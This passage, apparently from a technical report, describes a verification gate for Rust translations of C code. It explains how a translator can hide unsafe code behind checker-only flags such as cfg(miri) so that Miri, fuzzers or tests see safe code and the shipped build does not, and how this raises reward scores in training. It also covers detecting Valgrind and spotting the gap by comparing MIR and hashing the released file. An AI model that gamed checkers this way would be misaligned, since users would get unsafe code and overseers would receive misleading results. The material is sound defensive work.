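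### The running example under the gate

After the replacement, the two versions of `read_record` look like this to the compiler:

```rust
#[cfg(any())]               // was cfg(miri)
fn read_record(/* ... */) { /* the checked slice */ }

#[cfg(not(any()))]          // was cfg(not(miri))
fn read_record(/* ... */) { /* the raw copy */ }
```

Miri cannot call the original C function, so the test for the malformed record uses −1, the result the gate recorded from the C. The test passes the record in an 8-byte vector and expects `TooShort`. This time Miri interprets the raw copy. It checks the whole 12-byte range before copying, finds that the last 4 bytes are outside the allocation, and stops, reporting undefined behaviour. In a paper from January 2026, Rust developers show that such reports include the line that made the access and the line that allocated the memory. The gate would reject the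 translation even if the test had no assertion, because the illegal read alone makes Miri fail.

If the test passed the first 8 bytes of a 64-byte array, the extra 4 bytes would belong to the same allocation, and Miri could detect the read only through its experimental aliasing rules, which limit a reference to the bytes it covers. The option `-Zmiri-disable-stacked-borrows` turns these rules off, which is another reason for the gate to control `MIRIFLAGS`.

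Different parts of the gate expose the other versions of `copy_record`, provided that a test uses the malformed record:

| Condition for the checked slice | What makes Miri run the raw copy |
|---|---|
| `miri` | Replacing `miri` with `any()` |
| `any(miri, test, fuzzing)` | Replacing `miri`, and testing from a separate package so that `test` is off |
| `feature = "portable"` | Using the gate's package file, which does not request the feature |
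| `debug_assertions` | Running `cargo miri test --release` |
| A flag from the translator's build script | Leaving out the build script |

The gate also changes which code scores highest in training. In the earlier example that rewarded both safety and speed, the version with checked access only under Miri would now fail Miri, and its score would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. The version with checked access in every build would still score 1.4, which would now be the highest score.

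### Dependencies and the standard library

The replacement affects only the translated crate. Miri builds its own copy of the standard library, separate from the project, as Rust's instructions for Miri's contributors explain. That copy and the dependencies keep the flag. If the team removed the flag everywhere, these libraries would run code that their developers had excluded from Miri, some of which uses operations that Miri does not support. In bytes and tokio, Miri would warn about the casts from integers to pointers or stop at them, even if the translation was correct.

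If the flag stays on in dependencies, Miri does not check all the code that ships. For example, if a translation uses the `bytes` crate, a clean result covers the shipped version of the translation but the Miri version of `ptr_map`. The gate should list the dependencies that check the `miri` flag so that a reviewer knows which code Miri skipped. A team that relies heavily on one of these dependencies can make the replacement there too, and keep it if the tests still run.

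The translation can also conflict with a dependency. Suppose a library provides `fast_copy` only under `#[cfg(not(miri))]`, and the translation calls it under the same condition. After the replacement, the translation calls `fast_copy` under Miri too, but the library still omits it there, so compilation fails. The team then has to change the library or grant an exception. This failure is at least visible, unlike a checker-only path that produces a clean result.

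The replacement would also remove `miri_start`, the entry point that Miri needs for programs without the standard library. The gate can supply this function itself.

### Which exceptions to allow

The rules need to cover only flags whose values differ between a checked build and the shipped one. A gate that banned every flag would reject a lot of good code. For example, a choice between `unix` and `windows` needs no special approval if all the builds use the same target.

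The gate can allow modules under `#[cfg(test)]` that contain only tests and their helper functions, and Kani's proof harnesses under `#[cfg(kani)]`. It has to verify that none of this code replaces anything in the shipped program, as a mock imported outside the test module would.

Tests that Miri cannot run need a different rule. In the January 2026 paper, the developers report that Miri successfully ran more than 70% of the tests from over 100,000 Rust libraries, so some of a translation's tests will probably not run under it. The gate can leave `#[cfg_attr(miri, ignore)]` on these tests, but should count them as lost coverage. If a translation's tests call 270 of its 300 functions in an ordinary run but only 210 under Miri, the gate should report that Miri did not check 60 of the tested functions, and list their names.

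A sanitizer can check some of these functions because it runs compiled code, which can call the operating system and C libraries. AddressSanitizer, for example, would detect the illegal read from the 8-byte vector in `copy_record`. But according to the same paper, no current sanitizer can rule out all undefined behaviour, even in a single run, partly because sanitizers do not track provenance.

Miri is slow, so developers also use the flag to give it less work. A warning in the older driver recommends this over turning on MIR optimization. A test might try 10,000 records in an ordinary run and 10 under Miri. This is acceptable in a test because the function being tested stays the same, although the gate should record the smaller number. If the tests try record lengths in order from 1, those 10 records will never reach the maximum of 255. The gate should not allow the same shortcut in library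 code, where a smaller limit or a shorter loop would change the function itself.

A translator doesn't need approval for every `debug_assert!`, because the gate already runs its checks with debug assertions off. A second run with them on still helps catch wrong assumptions early.

Any other branch needs a written reason and tests of both sides. For a translated function like `ptr_map`, the record could be:

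```
flag      miri
reason    the Miri version is slower on compilers before Rust 1.65
checked   both versions return the same address for all test inputs
Miri      also run on the shipped version, in its default mode
review    when the project drops support for those compilers
```

The last line would have helped with the outdated comment in bytes. The reviewer should run Miri on the shipped branch where possible. If Miri finds undefined behaviour, the gate rejects the branch whatever reason the translator gave. If Miri cannot run the branch, tests of both branches show only that their results agree, and the record should list the shipped branch's memory accesses as unchecked.

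### What fixed settings leave open

Build scripts can cause differences that the log of compiler calls does not show. A script can turn on flags, but it can also write Rust code that the crate then includes, so the compiler can receive identical arguments in two builds and still compile different code. Cargo runs build scripts as ordinary programs even under Miri, and it passes them the target's flags in environment variables whose names begin with `CARGO_CFG_`. A script compiled without the `miri` flag can therefore still detect that the target has it.

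Leaving out the translator's build script solves this for the translation, but dependencies have their own build scripts. The team can run those scripts once, inspect the files they generate, and use the same files in every build. Cargo can also take a script's results from a configuration file, but only if the package declares a name under `links`, a setting meant for packages that use C libraries. One of Cargo's tests does this with an empty `build.rs`, which could not have compiled, so Cargo must have skipped it.

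Procedural macros run during compilation and can also read files and environment variables before they generate code. A gate can reject macros that the translator wrote and allow only published ones from a list. The listed macros still need review, because a macro fixed at one version can generate different code from one build to the next.

Ordinary source code can also read an environment variable during compilation. The macro `option_env!("CI")` expands to the variable's value, or to `None` if it is missing, and many build servers set `CI` automatically. A program could therefore change its behaviour without a configuration flag. Using the same list of variables for every build prevents this as long as the team ships the program that the gate compiled. If someone rebuilds the program with different variables, the gate's results may no longer apply.

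A library that ships as source code will always have this problem, because each user chooses the compiler, profile and features. The team can check a few common combinations in the gate and publish the list, but it can't control the settings of future applications. Dependency versions may also differ, because `Cargo.lock` fixes them only for the team's own builds, and an application that uses the library may get newer ones.

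Finally, a program can infer from its surroundings while it runs that something is checking it, and no build setting prevents that.

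## Comparing the compiled programs

Besides fixing the compiler's settings, a gate can build the release with and without the `miri` flag and compare the compiled translations. If they are identical, and the other settings match, an ordinary Miri run checks the code that ships, so the team doesn't need rewritten predicates or its own version of Miri. If they differ, something in the translation depends on the flag, even if a macro or a build script kept the name `miri` out of the source.

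### Building twice, then adding one flag

The gate first builds the release configuration twice and confirms that the results are identical. It then builds a third time with one checker's flag added and nothing else changed:

```
common="--emit=mir --remap-path-prefix=$PWD=/src"
target=x86_64-unknown-linux-gnu

RUSTFLAGS="$common"             cargo build --release --target $target
RUSTFLAGS="$common"             cargo build --release --target $target
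RUSTFLAGS="$common --cfg miri"  cargo build --release --target $target
```

Each build starts from an empty output directory at the same path, and the gate moves the results elsewhere before the next build. According to Rust's *Command-line Arguments*, `--emit=mir` writes a crate's MIR to a text file, and other values produce assembly code or object files. Cargo passes `RUSTFLAGS` to dependencies too, so a library such as bytes may also change, but every crate has its own MIR file. Because the commands name a target, Cargo does not pass the flag to build scripts and procedural macros. They don't receive it under Miri either.

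The two plain builds show whether the build is stable enough for a meaningful comparison. Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes independently checkable software, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical files. Its *Definitions* counts configuration flags as part of the environment, so the third build deliberately changes one part of the environment.

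Two builds can match by chance. If a build randomly produces one of two equally likely files, *k* builds all agree with probability 2 × (½)*ᵏ* = 2^(1−*k*), which is 1 in 2 for two builds and 1 in 16 for five. A gate can reasonably run a few extra builds when it first sets up a project, and it should repeat the builds on both sides of the comparison before it rejects a translation over a difference.

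For `copy_record`, the third build has a different `read_record`. Simplified, with `_1` for the buffer, `_2` for the claimed length and `_0` for the result, the MIR is:

```
// miri off
fn read_record(_1: &[u8], _2: usize) -> Result<Vec<u8>, TooShort> {
    _3 = from_elem::<u8>(const 0_u8, copy _2);
    _4 = as_ptr(copy _1);
    _5 = as_mut_ptr(&mut _3);
    copy_nonoverlapping::<u8>(copy _4, copy _5, copy _2);
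    _0 = Ok(move _3);
}

// miri on
fn read_record(_1: &[u8], _2: usize) -> Result<Vec<u8>, TooShort> {
    _3 = get::<RangeTo<usize>>(copy _1, RangeTo { end: copy _2 });
    _4 = map(move _3, {closure});
    _0 = ok_or(move _4, TooShort);
}
```

The gate reports that `read_record` depends on `miri` without analyzing what either version does. A reviewer can then see that only one version calls `get`, which checks the length. The function `copy_record` has the same MIR in both builds because it only calls `read_record`. With release settings, however, the compiler may copy a small function's body into its caller before printing the MIR, and the difference then appears in both functions. Turning off MIR optimization in all three builds, with a nightly compiler, confines the difference to `read_record`.

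A checker's build often contains extra functions, such as tests. These are usually harmless if no function from the shipped build calls them. But an extra method in a trait implementation can change what an existing call does. Suppose a trait has a default method `limit` that returns the claimed length, and the translator overrides it under `#[cfg(miri)]` with a method that never returns more than the buffer's length. The caller's MIR has the same call to `limit` in both builds, but the call runs different code. The gate should therefore also report every trait method that exists in only one build.

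### Whether the flag itself leaves a trace

A comparison of whole files could fail merely because the build command is different. Rust programs contain several hashes that depend on how someone built them. Cargo calculates one for symbol names, which identify functions in the compiled file, and another for the names of many output files. Rust's *compilation_files.rs* shows what goes into each:

| Difference between two builds | Hash in symbol names | Hash in file names |
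|---|---|---|
| A Cargo feature | Changes | Changes |
| The profile, or building for tests | Changes | Changes |
| `--cfg` in `RUSTFLAGS` | Stays the same | Changes, unless `--remap-path-prefix` is also present |

Cargo's developers leave `RUSTFLAGS` out of the symbol hash partly because it often contains absolute paths, which would make builds in different directories differ, and partly because profile-guided optimization changes these options between builds but needs the same symbol names. The file-name hash can end up inside a compiled library, so the `--remap-path-prefix` in the commands above removes one source of noise even though all the builds use the same directory.

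The compiler includes an identifier for the crate in each symbol's name. According to Rust's *StableCrateId*, this is a hash of the crate's name, the `-C metadata` value that Cargo supplies and some other data, which Rust's source shows to be the compiler version and whether the crate is an executable. The version is held in a variable called `CFG_VERSION`, which is unrelated to configuration flags. The rest of the symbol's name comes from the function's path, such as `records::read_record`, which is the same in both versions of the program. Adding `--cfg miri` therefore doesn't rename any function by itself.

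Rust also computes a crate hash. For a library, the hash comes from the metadata, which describes the library's contents to other crates. For an executable, the compiler combines hashes of the code and its libraries with the compiler options it tracks. A gate can test whether `--cfg` affects this hash by building once more with a random flag name that no code tests. If the result matches the plain build, an unused flag doesn't change the output, and any change under `miri` comes from code that responds to that flag. If the files differ, the gate can ignore the bytes that changed when it compares the `miri` build. The name should be random because a translator who knew it could write code that responds to it.

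Features produce more irrelevant differences, because requesting `portable` through Cargo changes the symbol names in the library and in every crate that depends on it, even if no code tests the feature. To avoid this, the gate can pass `--cfg 'feature="portable"'` directly to the compiler for the one crate. This keeps the symbol names the same but doesn't turn on any features that `portable` would have requested from dependencies.

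### Which level to compare

The gate can compare the program at several stages of compilation:

| Level | What it reveals | Harmless differences | How to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded source | Changes in the crate's text, including code from macros | Test modules, documentation, attributes that silence warnings | Compare matching functions and ignore those attributes |
| MIR | Changes in what each function does, even if nothing calls it | Test functions, bodies copied into callers | Compare matching functions with MIR optimization off |
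| Machine code | Also the effects of optimization and of checks that the compiler adds late | Instrumentation, symbol hashes, addresses, division into code-generation units | Use one unit, leave instrumentation out, and replace addresses with names |
| Whole-file hash | Any changed byte | All of the above, plus paths, metadata and debug information | Fix paths and strip debug information during the build |

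MIR is the best form for comparing the effects of most flags. Expanded source covers only one crate at a time and doesn't show the effects of compiler settings such as overflow checks, which appear in MIR as extra instructions. However, MIR doesn't show whether the program will include some of the standard library's precondition checks.

Compiling to machine code can also remove differences. For example, the two versions of `ptr_map` in bytes have different MIR but reportedly the same machine code on recent compilers. If a whole program compiles to identical machine code with `miri` on and off, that code is also a correct compilation of the version that Miri checked, assuming the compiler has no bug. It must therefore behave as that version does on any input for which Miri found no undefined behaviour. This holds only for the compiler, target and settings that the gate compared, so an application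 built with another compiler needs its own comparison.

#### Paths and metadata

Panic messages and debug information can contain source paths. Rust's *Remap source paths* explains how `--remap-path-prefix` replaces them, and recommends remapping both relative and absolute paths. Some paths remain, such as those in code generated by a build script. On Windows, the linker may write absolute paths and even compiler arguments into its debug files, so the words `--cfg miri` alone could make two of those files differ. Installing the standard library's source, which Miri needs, can also put the toolchain's own path into panic messages, so a machine set up for Miri may produce a different release file from one that isn't.

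Metadata makes library files harder to compare than executables. With the narrower remapping scopes, the metadata keeps its local paths because the compiler needs them. Rust's experimental *embed-metadata* option can move the full metadata into a separate file, leaving only a stub in the library. On a stable compiler, the gate can extract the object files from the library and compare them.

Whole-file comparison works best on Linux and without full debug information. According to a comment in Rust's reproducibility tests, executables with full debug information fail these tests when the compiler builds them in different directories, and executables for systems other than Linux are not reproducible.

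#### Code-generation units and instrumentation

According to Rust's *Codegen Options*, a non-incremental build by default divides each crate into up to 16 code-generation units, which LLVM can process in parallel. Adding a function under a flag may change how the compiler groups the other functions, and so how it optimizes them. In *rust non-determinism*, Wiedemann (2024) suspected that these units caused Rust packages in openSUSE, a Linux distribution, to vary from build to build. Using one unit helped in many cases and made compilation only 5–10% longer on a four-core virtual machine. A later message in *rust non-determinism* suggests that the units may be deterministic and only amplify variation from elsewhere. One unit is still simpler for a comparison, provided that the program is also released with one unit.

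Fuzzers and sanitizers add instructions to almost every function. Most of these are added after the compiler generates MIR, so the gate can compare MIR from the fuzzer's actual build. To compare machine code, the gate has to build the program with `--cfg fuzzing` but without the instrumentation.

Removing noise in the build is better than filtering it out afterwards. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that it can take considerable work to find out that two builds differ only in a timestamp or a user's name. Notes from a Reproducible Builds meeting rule out specialized comparison tools altogether and recommend making stripping part of the build. A flag comparison can't be quite so strict, because a harmless test module also changes the output. But each filter could hide a real difference, so the gate should keep its filters few and specific.

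### Flags that act only together

Suppose the translator changes the predicate in `copy_record` to `all(miri, test)`:

| `miri` | `test` | `read_record` |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Raw copy |
| On | Off | Raw copy |
| Off | On | Raw copy |
| On | On | Checked slice |

A gate that adds only `miri` or only `test` finds no difference. But `cargo miri test` sets both flags for the library's unit tests, so Miri interprets the checked slice. The gate therefore has to add all the flags that a checker sets in the same build.

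Three independent flags already give eight combinations. The gate doesn't need them all, because a checker's result depends only on the combination that the checker used. It needs one comparison with the release build for each combination in use:

| Checker | Flags that differ from the default release build |
|---|---|
| Unit tests with `cargo test` | `test`, `debug_assertions` |
| Unit tests with `cargo miri test` | `miri`, `test`, `debug_assertions` |
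| Unit tests with `cargo miri test --release` | `miri`, `test` |
| `cargo fuzz run` with its default settings | `fuzzing`, `debug_assertions`, `sanitize = "address"` |

Features requested only for tests belong in these sets too. If a full set produces a difference, testing smaller sets can help find the cause. In the example, removing either flag makes the difference disappear, so the code must depend on both.

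For `test`, the gate can add `--cfg test` instead of building a test program. The compiler then includes the modules under `#[cfg(test)]` but keeps the ordinary `main` function. If a test module uses a library that is available only to tests, this build fails, and the gate has to compare the MIR of the real test program instead.

Builds that match under one set of flags don't show that the translation is correct. If `copy_record` used the raw copy in every configuration, the builds would all match and all read 4 bytes too many. Matching builds can also behave differently at run time. Miri reports one processor by default, so a program could use the checked slice on a machine with one processor and the raw copy on any other. Every build would contain both paths, so comparing the compiled code would find no difference. A match only lets the gate apply a checker's result to the shipped code,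 which still contains any errors the checker missed.

### Comparing debug and release builds by running them

This method doesn't work for comparing the `dev` and `release` profiles, because they are meant to produce different code. Their optimization levels and overflow-check settings differ, so nearly every function would compile differently, and the few differences that mattered would be too hard to find.

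The gate can narrow the comparison by keeping the release profile's optimization level and turning on only debug assertions. Overflow checks follow that setting unless set separately, so the gate has to turn them off explicitly. The remaining differences in MIR should be mainly in functions that contain a `debug_assert!` or test the flag, so a reviewer can list those functions and check them.

The gate can compare the profiles as they are by differential testing, using two Rust programs instead of one in C and one in Rust. It runs both on the same inputs in separate processes, so a crash in one does not stop the other. With suitable records, this would expose both the length check and the `input.next()` call that disappeared from release builds in the earlier examples.

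Each disagreement needs an explanation, but not every one is a fault in the release build. If an addition panics in the debug build and wraps in the release build, the C may wrap too. A gate that has the original C can check by running it on the same input.

Some programs also produce different outputs from the same build and input. For example, a program may print the entries of a Rust `HashMap` without sorting them, and their order varies from run to run by default. Running each build twice on the same input shows which differences are unrelated to the profile.

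Comparing the two Rust builds can't find a mistake that both builds share. Nearly all the defects that Hassnain rebuilt were of this kind, so the comparison with C is still necessary.

### Checking the shipped file itself

Some tools need no special build. Valgrind runs an ordinary compiled program on a simulated processor and tracks which bytes of memory the program may use. A binary-only fuzzer, such as AFL++ in its QEMU emulator mode, observes which parts of the compiled program each input reaches and uses this to choose further inputs. Neither tool recompiles the program, so the `miri`, `fuzzing` and `test` flags stay off and the program contains none of the checker-only code they select.

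If the malformed record were in its own 8-byte heap block, Valgrind would report that `copy_record` reads beyond the block. But a real program may well read its input into one large buffer and pass part of it to the function. The extra 4 bytes would then belong to the same block, and Valgrind would report nothing. Reading 4 extra bytes rarely causes a crash, so the fuzzer would probably miss the read in both cases unless it compared the output with the C program's.

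Machine code contains less information than MIR, so these tools miss faults that Miri can detect:

| Fault | Valgrind | Binary-only fuzzer | Miri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read beyond a heap block | Reports it | Finds it if the program crashes or its output is wrong | Reports it |
| Read beyond a slice but inside its block | Misses it | Finds it if the output is wrong | May report it through the aliasing rules |
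| Illegal read that the optimizer deleted | Misses it | Misses it | Reports it |
| Pointer with the wrong provenance | Misses it if the address is valid | Finds it if the compiled program misbehaves | Reports it in strict mode, and may miss it otherwise |
| Illegal read inside a C library | Can report it | Finds it if the program crashes or its output is wrong | Usually cannot run the library |

The Miri column holds only if the test reaches the fault and Miri interprets the shipped version. A read that the optimizer deleted does no harm in the file the gate checked, but the next compiler version can leave it in. This matters most for a library that ships as source code, because other people will compile it again.

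The shipped program still verifies its checksums, so a binary-only fuzzer needs a way to repair them. Without optional memory checks, the fuzzer may also miss an illegal access that a sanitizer would have caught. Binary-only fuzzing is therefore best used in addition to cargo-fuzz, with a shorter run on the file users will receive.

Programs can detect these tools too. Valgrind provides an instruction sequence that a program can use to check whether it is running under Valgrind. The sequence remains in the shipped file, where a reviewer can search for it, but a program could also detect Valgrind by measuring how slowly it runs.

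### Recording which program passed

The final step ensures that users receive the program the gate checked. The gate calculates a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, of the release file and stores it with the results. The release script publishes a file only if its hash matches the stored one. A similar rule for source files would have kept FLOURINE's rejected drafts out of its artifact.

The team has to hash the final file, because stripping debug information or embedding a signature afterwards changes the hash. It can make stripping part of the build. For a signed file, it can calculate the hash after signing, once it has confirmed that only the signature changed.

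A hash of the release file is enough for Valgrind, a binary-only fuzzer and the comparison with C, which all run that file. Miri and cargo-fuzz use builds of their own, so the record also has to show how their results relate to it. For a corrected `copy_record` that checks the length in every build, it could contain:

```
release file    SHA-256 of the stripped program
inputs          hashes of the source, Cargo.lock and build settings
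compiler        exact version and target
C comparison    passed on the release file
Valgrind        passed on the release file
Miri            passed with miri and test on
                shipped functions have the same MIR as in the release build
cargo-fuzz      passed with --no-cfg-fuzzing and debug assertions off
                shipped functions have the same MIR as in the release build
```

If a translation needed an approved exception, the line for that checker would list the functions whose MIR differs. The gate has to run again after any change to the source, the compiler or a dependency.

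The record is only as trustworthy as the server that wrote it. If the build is reproducible, other people can confirm that the file came from the source. In *Reproducible Build*, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) calls a result verified when someone has independently reproduced it. Several parties can then agree on the correct file and treat any deviation as suspect. To reproduce the build, they need every input identified exactly, by version or hash, as GitLab's *Reproducible Builds* recommends. They would still have to repeat the checks to confirm the recorded results.

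People who install a translated program with `cargo install` compile it themselves, so they never receive the file that the gate checked. The team can publish the inputs and the expected hash, so that a user who builds with the same compiler, settings and dependency versions can compare hashes. If the hashes differ, the user has to find out why before relying on the recorded results.
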